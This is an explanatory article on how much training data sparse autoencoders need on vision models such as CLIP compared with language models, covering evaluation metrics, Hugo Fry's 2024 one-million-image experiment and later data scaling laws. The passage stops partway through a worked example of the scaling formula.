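# How much training data sparse autoencoders need on vision models and on language models

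## Sparse autoencoders and how their training data is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, such as a language model or a vision model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the larger network computes as it processes an input. The SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers hope that a person can tell what each pattern stands for, such as a closing bracket, a legal citation or a blue feather. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks reach their outputs by studying their internal parts.

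SAEs for language models typically train on hundreds of millions to billions of activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) points out that little work has tested whether they need that many. In 2024, an SAE trained on about a million images produced abstract, readable features. However, an image and a token are different units, and producing readable features is only one of several things a successful SAE might do, so these figures don't establish that vision models need hundreds of times less data.

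### From neurons to latents

Each neuron in a network is one number in the list of activations. Some neurons can be interpreted on their own, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis that superposition causes this. The paper uses activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. These have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. A model that needs more features than that can let their directions overlap a little. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together, so this works only if few features are active at once. Each feature then spreads over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

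An SAE searches for those directions. Call the activation $x$, a list of $d$ numbers. The SAE has $n$ units, its latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$; $n$ is the dictionary width. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, an encoder computes how strongly each latent is active and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

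$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to the strengths in $z$. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

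The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latent strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. A TopK SAE trains on reconstruction error alone. It keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active latents directly.

In a toy example, the input is $x = (1.2, 1.7)$ and three latents have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. There are no biases, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so the latents have activations of 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 2.08, and the decoder returns $(1.248, 1.664)$, a squared error of 0.0036. The penalty leads to the same choice. At $\lambda = 0.1$, an exact reconstruction from the first two latents has a loss of $0.1 \times (1.2 + 1.7) = 0.29$, while the approximate one from the third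 latent has a loss of $0.0036 + 0.208$, or about 0.212. (A ReLU encoder would need negative biases on the first two latents to keep them at zero.) The penalty also shrinks activations. Lowering the third latent's activation from 2.08 to 2.03 makes the reconstruction worse but reduces the total loss slightly, to about 0.209. Gao and colleagues give this consistent shrinking as one reason to prefer TopK.

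Three other variants come up often. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a whole batch of activations, so one activation can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value falls below it. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones to keep general concepts from splitting into narrow ones.

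### From text and images to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, it computes one activation vector per token, and each vector is one training example for an SAE. The vector also depends on the surrounding text, so the token "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

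Vision transformers treat images in much the same way. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. Each patch becomes a patch token. They add one more token, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. Its final state serves as the model's summary of the image. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, 32-pixel squares give 49 patches and 14-pixel squares give 256.

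Most SAE work on vision models uses two families: CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained CLIP's image and text encoders together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. The training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for mismatched pairs in the batch. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn by self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that has received a different view of the same image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, suspect that this difference affects which features an SAE can find, because captions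 link images that mean the same thing but look nothing alike.

### What a million data points can mean

Someone who trains an SAE on a vision transformer has to choose which token positions to use. For the same set of images, this choice changes the amount of training data by more than a factor of 100.

| Activations taken from each 224-pixel image | Per image | From one million images |
|---|---|---|
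| Class token only | 1 | 1 million |
| All positions, 32-pixel patches (CLIP ViT-B/32) | 50 | 50 million |
| All positions, 16-pixel patches (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 197 | 197 million |
| All positions, 14-pixel patches (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 257 | 257 million |

Published runs differ in how many activations they take from each image. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on the class token alone, the patches alone, or all positions. Each was trained for one pass over ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, which gives about 1.28 million activations for a class-token SAE and about 64 million for an SAE on all positions. Stevens and colleagues also used ImageNet-1k but trained on 100 million patch activations, fewer than half of those their CLIP model produces from it. Their run used no more images than a class-token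 run from *Prisma* but nearly eighty times as many activations.

Repetition also complicates the count. Ghosh and colleagues streamed fresh text through the language model and used each selected activation once, while Cunningham and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries for ten epochs, or ten passes over the same activations. A training run therefore has at least three sizes: the number of separate images (or documents), the number of unique activations, and the number of presentations, which counts repeats. For example, training for ten epochs on all positions of 100,000 images in CLIP ViT-B/32 uses 100,000 images, 5 million unique activations and 50 million presentations. Any of the three could appear in an abstract as the amount of data.

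The number of images limits which concepts can appear in the training data at all. If no image contains an accordion, no activation will represent one. The number of activations presented to the SAE, counting repeats, determines the number of training steps for a given batch size. Unique activations are not independent of one another, because many can come from the same image. Twenty patches of the same blue sky probably teach an SAE little more than two would. Text has the same problem in a milder form. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues drew about 7 million activations from 10,000 documents, roughly 700 from each, so those activations were not independent samples.

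### What it means to recover a concept

Even with the units settled, "a million images are enough to recover the model's concepts" could mean that the SAE reconstructs activations well, that its latents are interpretable, or that retraining finds the same latents. Each of these is measured differently, and one can hold without another. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with latents that nobody can interpret, or have readable latents that a second SAE, trained from a different random start, does not find.

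Reconstruction quality is usually reported as explained variance. Gao and colleagues divide the SAE's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, and explained variance is one minus that ratio. An SAE can explain most of the variance using few of its latents. One of the class-token SAEs in *Prisma*, from an early layer of CLIP, explains 96% of the variance with under 3% of its 49,152 latents ever active. Presumably the class token contains little information about the image at that layer, so its activations don't vary much.

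Explained variance means little without L0, the average number of latents active on one activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for language-model SAEs, recommend comparing SAEs across a range of L0 from 20 to 200. Many of the ReLU SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all positions of CLIP have an L0 above 1,000, although each activation has only 768 numbers. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the dimension of the activation, so 98% explained variance is unremarkable at that L0. Even at a low L0, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned anything about the model's structure. An SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly at an L0 of 1 by giving each one its own latent.

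A related measure, loss recovered, is based on how much worse the model's predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 0% means the predictions are as bad as when the activation is deleted, and 100% means they are no worse than before. Deleting an activation harms a language model's predictions so much that even mediocre reconstructions score high. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

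Dead latents are those that never activate on the data examined. They waste some of the SAE's width, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. Papers define them differently. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) counts a latent as alive if it activates on at least one token of the evaluation set, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead uses the similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. The 10-million-token threshold cannot be used for a class-token SAE on ImageNet, because its whole training run is only 1.28 million activations. A live latent is also not necessarily useful, and a latent for something rare may look dead on a small sample.

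The simplest way to check a latent's readability is to look at its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it is most active. These can correct a hasty interpretation. Stevens and colleagues searched an SAE on DINOv2 for a "Brazil" latent and found one that responded to their pictures of Brazil, but its top-activating images from ImageNet were lamps. However, top-activating examples leave out weaker activations, where a latent may respond to something else, and a person can inspect only a small share of tens of thousands of latents.

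In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions or, in the older version that Cunningham and colleagues used, their correlation with the real activations. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" received a high score.

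The score also leaves out how abstract a latent is. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. In many settings the scores came out close to those for the trained models. The latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which is easy to describe and easy to predict. A good average score is therefore compatible with a dictionary made up largely of surface features, such as exact words. (Abstract features, by contrast, join inputs of different form by their meaning.)

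Sparse probing starts from a concept with existing labels, such as the sentiment of a review. The experimenter picks the $k$ latents (often just one) whose activations differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy means that the SAE has concentrated the concept in those latents. Most concepts have no labelled dataset, so the test leaves them out.

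Small differences on these tests are often noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on one unchanged SAE. He estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it reaches 0.035 in accuracy on one-latent probing, or 0.016 on automated interpretability. Two other tests in the suite, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, switch off the latents tied to one concept and check that other concepts remain. Chanin found that scores on both could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and advises against using either test.

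Feature absorption is a fault that top-activating examples tend to hide. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A separate latent for the word "short" had absorbed the "starts with S" direction. Training for sparsity favors this because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. The same thing happened in a toy model with four features, after training on 100 million activations, whenever one feature appeared only alongside another. More data of the same kind is unlikely to fix absorption, because absorption lowers the training loss. The standard measure of absorption relies on first-letter spelling tasks, which have no direct equivalent for images, and it covers only this one kind of hierarchy.

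To check whether a retrained SAE learns the same latents, researchers first have to pair the latents of the two SAEs, because latents come in no fixed order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The pairing method seems to matter little, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an overlap of about 98% between the latents matched this way and those matched by taking each latent's nearest neighbour.

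Paulo and Belrose found that two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model, shared only 30% of their latents when the runs differed only in random seed. This overlap doesn't measure interpretability, since two SAEs can share a latent that nobody can interpret. An unshared latent can still be meaningful. In a smaller SAE, one unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer, often foreign, words.

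## The 2024 experiment with one million images

The idea that a million images are enough for abstract, readable features goes back to a single SAE, which Hugo Fry described in *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Package saev*, OSU NLP Group's documentation for a toolkit that trains SAEs on vision models, lists Fry's SAE as the first public one on a vision transformer.

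The vision model was CLIP ViT-Large, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions. Fry took the activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output, at the 22nd of the model's 24 layers. He used only the class token because he wanted latents that concern the whole image, and he picked a late layer to get more abstract concepts. Both choices favour abstract features. By contrast, a text SAE normally trains on every token, including commas and parts of words.

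The images came from ImageNet-1k. Its roughly 1.28 million class-token activations are the "million" that readers of the post went on to discuss.

Fry took the rest of the training setup from work on language models and hardly had to tune the settings. He trained 65,536 latents, or 64 for each dimension of the activation, with a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ of 0.00008. He also used ghost gradients, an extra training term that helps latents become active again after they stop activating.

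### The latents and the checks on them

Fry showed the 16 images that most activated each latent. One latent grouped French things, including the national football team's kit and a Dassault Rafale fighter jet. Others responded to Turkey, the First World War, the 1950s, taxidermy, or animals eating other animals. The top images for a Doctor Who latent included a penguin in the scarf Tom Baker wore as the Doctor. These latents count as abstract features because they group images that look nothing alike. The SAE also had latents for pixelation and chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes that a lens can leave along edges), which depend on a picture's form rather than its subject.

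Some of the labels are less certain than they look. The top images for the Italy latent include Italian writing, a dog in a photo with a web address ending in ".it", and a surprising number of ambulances. The Harry Potter latent has many bridges. Fry attributed the ambulances and bridges to the limited range of pictures in ImageNet. But 16 images aren't enough to tell whether the Italy latent stands for Italy or partly for Italian text.

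He also chose these examples from his favourites, so they don't show how common readable latents are. The post includes two checks that go beyond these examples.

The first is feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the chosen latent responds strongly, so the image isn't limited to what the available photographs contain. For a latent that seemed to stand for tennis, the result had rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters ATP (Association of Tennis Professionals). Fry published three more, for border terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches. All four are things a camera can capture directly. He published none for France or the 1950s, although those are the latents that make the SAE look remarkable. He found that the method needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on the whole dictionary.

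The second check is a web app game in which players see which latents an image activates and try to guess the image. A reader named Arthur commented that this was the only interpretability result in the post that nobody could criticise as cherry-picked, because it showed that the top latents for arbitrary images made sense. Fry agreed that he should have given it more prominence.

The game removes one kind of selection, since the image determines which latents appear. But Fry offered it as entertainment and did not report how often players guess correctly, so there is no score to compare with one for a text SAE. Players also mostly see latents that are strongly active on ordinary images. They could play for hours without learning anything about the latents that rarely activate, which turned out to be most of the dictionary.

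To check whether CLIP's own neurons were as readable as the latents, Fry looked at the top images for neurons in the layer's MLP, the block of neurons that ends each transformer layer. Every neuron seemed to mix unrelated things, typically three or four. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so he also compared these directions with those of the latents, leaving out the rarely active latents. About half of the latents he compared matched at least one neuron's direction better than random vectors did, and most of those matched fewer than five. The rest had no such match, so the SAE had not simply copied the neurons.

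### How much of the dictionary was in use

On average, 26 latents were active on each image. The SAE explained 86% of the variance, which Fry said was lower than he would like. CLIP's loss on ImageNet fell from 1.895 to 1.775 when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, though this may be because ImageNet is a narrow dataset.

No latent was dead on a sample of 524,288 images, but this test is easy to pass because a latent counts as alive if it activates on just one image. At 26 active latents per image, the sample contains about 13.6 million latent activations, an average of 208 per latent.

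These figures don't measure how many of CLIP's concepts the SAE missed. That number can't be calculated from the 14% of variance left unexplained, because a rare concept contributes almost nothing to the total variance. A concept that appears in one image in 100,000 would turn up about 13 times in ImageNet-1k, and an SAE could omit it with almost no increase in reconstruction error. To measure coverage, Fry would have needed a list of concepts that CLIP represents and a way to look for each one in the dictionary.

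Fry found that most of the dictionary was redundant. He plotted the latents by how often they activated, how strongly on average, and their label entropy. Label entropy measures how widely a latent's activating images spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is zero for a latent that activates only on border terriers and highest for one that activates equally on every class.

The latents fell into two clusters. Almost all were in a cluster that activated weakly and rarely, on apparently random images. Anthropic had earlier found a similar "ultra-low density" cluster in an SAE for a language model. In Fry's SAE, the encoder directions in this cluster were so similar that he regarded the whole cluster as a single feature, although tens of thousands of its latents counted as alive by the usual measure.

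Fry concluded that he had probably made the dictionary too wide, so he trained another SAE with 16,384 latents, a quarter as many. The results were very similar. One image activated 6,458 of the narrower SAE's latents (39%), although the average was again about 26. If one image in a thousand did this, those images alone would contribute about 6.5 to the average. So a low average L0 doesn't guarantee that every image activates only a few latents.

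The cluster has at least two possible explanations. Fry suspected that ImageNet, where 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, doesn't need many features, which would leave the extra latents with nothing to learn. But a million images might also be too few to train so many latents, in which case the activations contain rarer features that the SAE failed to separate. Comparing it with the narrower SAE can't show which explanation is right, because both were trained on the same images. Training on a million images from a more varied dataset would be more informative. Fry hoped to use LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images that was unavailable at the time, but that would have changed both the variety and the amount of data.

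On either reading, what a million images produced was a modest number of good latents. It was nowhere near 65,536 separate concepts.

### A second SAE on CLIP

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, independently trained SAEs on CLIP at about the same time as Fry. They used CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images. Their main model was a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network without patch tokens, and they repeated the work on two vision transformers. They trained on CLIP's final embedding, which is one vector per image, so their training set was within a few times the size of Fry's.

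Rao and colleagues named latents automatically, whereas Fry named them by looking at pictures. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the researchers could compare each latent's decoder direction with the embeddings of 20,000 common English words and assign the nearest word. A latent named "asleep" responded to sleeping animals of different species, including in datasets that the SAE was not trained on.

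Rao and colleagues ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched their assigned words, then ran a user study on latents sampled from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. This makes the study a better guide to the whole dictionary than hand-picked examples. Participants judged whether the images that most activated a latent had something in common. They rated the SAE's latents as clearly more consistent than CLIP's original features. But latents that matched their words less closely got lower ratings, and some near the bottom of the ranking did not correspond to any consistent concept.

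The study also gives some indirect evidence about coverage. Rao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latents and compared them with classifiers on the original CLIP features:

| Classification accuracy, CLIP ViT-B/16 | From SAE latents | From original features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 82.1% | 83.1% |

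The SAE kept nearly all the information that these tasks need. This doesn't show that it found all the concepts, because a classifier can combine many latents to recognise a class that has no latent of its own. In a more direct test, Rao and colleagues matched latents by name to human-labelled scene attributes and measured the overlap with the labels. The SAE scored 18.3 out of 100, against 22.0 for searching the images with CLIP directly. They thought a far larger dataset and dictionary would be worth trying, especially for fine distinctions between classes.

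Fry had tried a similar way of naming latents. He mapped each latent's encoder direction into CLIP's shared space and compared it with the text "A photo of a ..." completed with each ImageNet class name, but the best matches did not explain the latents. As far as he remembered, decoder directions worked no better, though he spent less than a day on the whole attempt. In *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, the forum user LawrenceC found the failure somewhat surprising if the latents capture what matters to CLIP, but less so if they only capture the most prominent ways in which the images vary.

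The contrast with Rao and colleagues may have a simpler cause. Their SAE worked on vectors already in the shared space, while Fry's activations still had to pass through more layers. Rao and colleagues also chose labels from 20,000 words, while Fry used ImageNet's 1,000 class names, none of which would be a good label for France or the 1950s.

### Image datasets or vision itself

Most of the later interest in Fry's experiment comes from the comments on it. Arthur wrote that he was surprised it had worked with a million data points and no new techniques, because he and his colleagues used a thousand times as many data points even for small language models. He added that the features seemed extremely abstract, though he called this a subjective impression.

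The factor of a thousand only compares the amounts of data researchers chose to use. Fry did not train a text SAE on a million activations. A million tokens of English is only about 750,000 words, or eight novels, so the training text would have covered far fewer subjects than a million photographs. The SAE might still have produced many striking latents. Fry also reported results for only one amount of image data, so readers can't tell from the post whether 100,000 images would have given the same latent for France.

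LawrenceC was surprised too, both by this and by how much easier vision seemed to interpret than text in general. Part of this made sense to him, because feature visualisation works by changing an input gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words. That doesn't explain why an SAE would need less data. If vision does need fewer data points for concepts of comparable complexity, he wondered, is this "a statement about image datasets or about vision in general"?

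The dataset explanation is that ImageNet contains few concepts and repeats each one often. It has nearly 1,300 images per class on average, so a single pass includes many images of border terriers, for example. Ordinary web text covers far more subjects, most of which come up rarely. If this is the main cause, SAEs should need much more data when trained on images as varied as web text, and much less when trained on text that covers a narrow range of subjects.

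The other explanation, which LawrenceC suggested in a parenthesis, is that abstract concepts may be more useful for prediction in vision because the simple alternatives are weaker there. A language model can predict a good deal of text from short word sequences (n-grams). After "the United", for example, "States" is a good guess whatever the document is about. Sequences with gaps (skip n-grams) and rules of grammar help in the same way. Training therefore rewards a language model for representing many such patterns, and an SAE has to find them along with the abstract features. If images offer fewer such shortcuts, abstract concepts should make up more of what a vision model represents, and the difference would remain even with varied images.

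This argument needs another step to support a conclusion about data. A model with many surface features may need only a wider dictionary, not more training examples for each abstract feature. The surface features would also have to interfere with learning the abstract ones, perhaps by taking up latents that could otherwise have represented them, or by dominating the reconstruction error so that the abstract features receive little training. LawrenceC did not address this.

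CLIP is also an awkward test of a claim about vision in general, because the captions it was trained on could account for the abstract features. A caption is more likely to mention a wedding than the texture of the tablecloth. An SAE on DINO, which learns without captions, would separate the effects of vision and language somewhat better.

Fry was also surprised, because he had expected CLIP's representations of images to be about as complex as those of text. He reasoned that an image generator can turn a text prompt into a picture and a captioning model can then recover the text, which suggests that the picture contains most or all of the information in the text. This is plausible for a sentence or two, but a language model also processes long documents full of arguments and dialogue that no single picture could hold. A picture also usually contains a lot that its caption leaves out. The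 comparison gives no reason to expect vision to need less data. It also doesn't account for how often each concept appears in the training set, which probably matters more to an SAE than how much information one image or sentence contains.

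## How many different activations a text autoencoder needs

Researchers have trained text SAEs on widely varying amounts of data. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues typically trained on 5 to 50 million activations for one to three epochs, and a run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens.

Token budgets in 2026 still differ a lot. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses one billion tokens for the same width, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses 150 million per SAE. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside about nine billion tokens of educational web text to train a suite of SAEs. The number of tokens per latent also varies. Gao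 and colleagues used about 2,500, and *Beyond Token Scale* uses about 15,000.

None of these budgets is a measured requirement. Naihin and Stambler followed a community recipe based on *SAEBench*, which makes their results easier to compare with other people's. They used only 2 to 50 million tokens for some smaller experiments. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic chose the length of their largest run to minimize training loss for a fixed amount of compute. Neither choice shows whether fewer activations would have done as well. Also, a run that uses each activation once has as many unique activations as presentations, so its budget can't show which of the two the SAE needed.

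### What repetition cannot add

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of all activations, and the training set consists of $U$ independent activations. The chance that the set contains no example of the feature is

$$(1-p)^U \approx e^{-pU}$$

If the feature is active on one activation in a million, a set of one million activations has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a set of five million has a 0.7% chance. Training for a hundred epochs on the smaller set doesn't change the 37%, because the extra epochs only help the SAE fit features that are already in the set.

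A single example is rarely enough. The SAE has to learn the feature's direction and how strong the signal must be before the latent activates, and every example also contains other active features. The expected number of examples is $pU$, so five million activations would contain about five examples of the one-in-a-million feature. That is probably too few to separate the feature from whatever else those five passages had in common.

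The formula is also too optimistic for real text, because activations from the same document are not independent. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about accordions, each document has 1,000 tokens, and the accordion feature is active on 100 tokens in that document. Then $p$ is one in 100,000, and the formula gives essentially no chance that 10 million activations miss the feature. But those activations come from only 10,000 documents, and the chance that none of the documents is about accordions is 37%. For a rare subject, the number of separate documents can matter much more than the number of activations.

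### Rare concepts and dictionary width

Even with enough examples, an SAE needs enough latents to have one for a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues tested this with SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. They gave the model a short text that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether it specifically described the concept. The largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

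Templeton and colleagues then compared whether an SAE had a latent for a concept with how often the concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). For an SAE with $n$ live latents, the chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50% at a threshold frequency slightly below $1/n$. The widest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. The same relation held for the two smaller SAEs. They extended it to estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

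If the SAE also needs a fixed number of examples, $c$, to learn each feature, then a feature with frequency $1/n$ requires $cn$ activations. Doubling the dictionary would then double the data required. Templeton and colleagues proposed this proportionality but did not test it by training the same SAE on different amounts of data.

The relation has other weaknesses. Counting names misses passages that describe a thing without naming it, and it can count the verb "lead" as the metal. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a rare concept might lack a latent because Claude represents it poorly. A missing latent doesn't mean the information is gone, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

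The number of live latents is uncertain too. By the coverage formula, a working latent that activates once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never activating in the 10-million-token sample that Templeton and colleagues used to identify dead latents. The widest SAE may therefore have had more than 12 million working latents.

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before reconstruction stopped improving grew more slowly than the autoencoder's width $n$. It grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so doubling the width took only 1.5 to 1.6 times as many tokens. They noted that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. They measured only the length of training, so we can't tell from their result how many of the activations had to be different.

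### Trading new activations for repeated ones

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the number of unique activations and the number of presentations separately, because unique activations take up a lot of storage. Storing 1.28 billion activations from the language model Llama-3.1 8B takes about 10.5 terabytes, while storing 20 million takes about 164 gigabytes.

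Koriagin and colleagues ran the model on web text, took activations from layer 15, and trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. They tested four dictionary widths, from 16,000 to 128,000 latents, and three training lengths: 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion presentations. For each combination they tried eight numbers of unique activations, making 96 runs in total. The SAE trained once on each activation in the largest set and 128 times on each activation in the smallest, which was 1/128 the size. They then measured explained variance on a million tokens of text not used in training.

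When trained on the smallest set, one million unique activations presented 128 times each, the 16,000-latent SAE explained 0.580 of the variance, compared with 0.639 for the best run of the same length. That loss is larger than the gain from making the dictionary eight times wider, which raised the best result from 0.639 to 0.673. Still, the SAE trained on a million activations reached about 90% of the best score for its width and training length.

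With only one million unique activations, widening the SAE from 32,000 to 64,000 latents barely changed the score, from 0.587 to 0.586. The 64,000-latent SAE is the closest text counterpart to Fry's in width and amount of data, but explained variance can't be compared directly between CLIP and Llama.

The small set may do worse because it has too few examples of rare features, as the coverage argument predicts. The typical latent had enough examples, since with 32 latents active on each activation, a million activations give 32 million latent activations, or about 2,000 for each of 16,000 latents. The SAE may also have overfitted, learning chance patterns in those million activations over 128 passes, which would also lower its score on new text. The held-out scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

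Explained variance rose quickly with the number of unique activations, then levelled off. For each width and training length, the table gives the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best score, which is in brackets.

| Latents | 128 million presentations | 640 million presentations | 1.28 billion presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (0.639) | 20 million (0.652) | 20 million (0.653) |
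| 32,000 | 16 million (0.661) | 40 million (0.680) | 40 million (0.681) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (0.665) | 80 million (0.700) | 80 million (0.703) |
| 128,000 | 16 million (0.673) | 80 million (0.711) | 160 million (0.720) |

Koriagin and colleagues report these results as ranges, such as 20 to 40 million for 16,000 latents and 160 to 320 million for 128,000. The lower number is the smallest set that was good enough, and the upper number is the next size they tried. For 16,000 latents, 20 million was enough and 10 million was not, so the actual threshold is probably between those two.

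At the longest training length, every width needed about 1,250 unique activations per latent, and half that number was not enough. This supports the proportional rule that Templeton and colleagues suggested, but only roughly, because the numbers of activations tested were a factor of two apart. Making the dictionary eight times wider could therefore have raised the true threshold by anything from four to sixteen times. Growth in proportion to $n^{0.7}$ would also fit, and that exponent is not far from those that Gao and colleagues found for training length.

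The number of presentations also matters, especially for wide dictionaries. The 128,000-latent SAE improved from 0.673 to 0.720 as training grew from 128 million to 1.28 billion presentations. Its threshold was only 16 million in the shortest runs because training stopped before even fresh data could produce a high score. With 16,000 latents, a set of 20 million activations presented 64 times scored at least 0.648, higher than 128 million fresh activations presented once. Comparing those two runs only by their number of unique activations would lead to the wrong conclusion that less data is better.

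Fry's SAE had only about 20 activations per latent, far fewer than 1,250. But the figure of 1,250 comes from reconstruction alone, so we can't tell from it how many activations an SAE needs before it has a latent for France.

### A formula for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues summarized the 96 runs with a scaling law, a formula that predicts explained variance from width, unique activations and presentations. It treats each repeat of the data as worth a little less than the one before. Let $N$ be the number of presentations, so that $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. If the value of a repeat declines as $e^{-r/R^*}$, adding up the value from $r = 0$ to $R$ gives an effective number of activations:

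$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With few repeats, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $N$, and repeated data is nearly as good as new data. With very many, it approaches a limit of $U(1 + R^*)$, and further training on the same set adds almost nothing. The fitted law, with $n$ for the dictionary width, is

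$$R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The first subtracted term is the reduction caused by too few latents, and the second is the reduction caused by too little effective data. The constants reproduce the measurements when $n$ is expressed in thousands of latents and $U$ and $N$ in millions of activations.

Take an SAE with 32,000 latents, 40 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations. The data repeats $R = 1280/40 - 1 = 31$ times after the first pass, and $R^*$ is $103.3 \times 32^{-0.526}$, or about 16.7. The effective number of activations is then

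$$N_{\text{eff}} = 40\left[1 + 16.7\left(1 - e^{-31/16.7}\right)\right] \approx 603 \text{ million}$$

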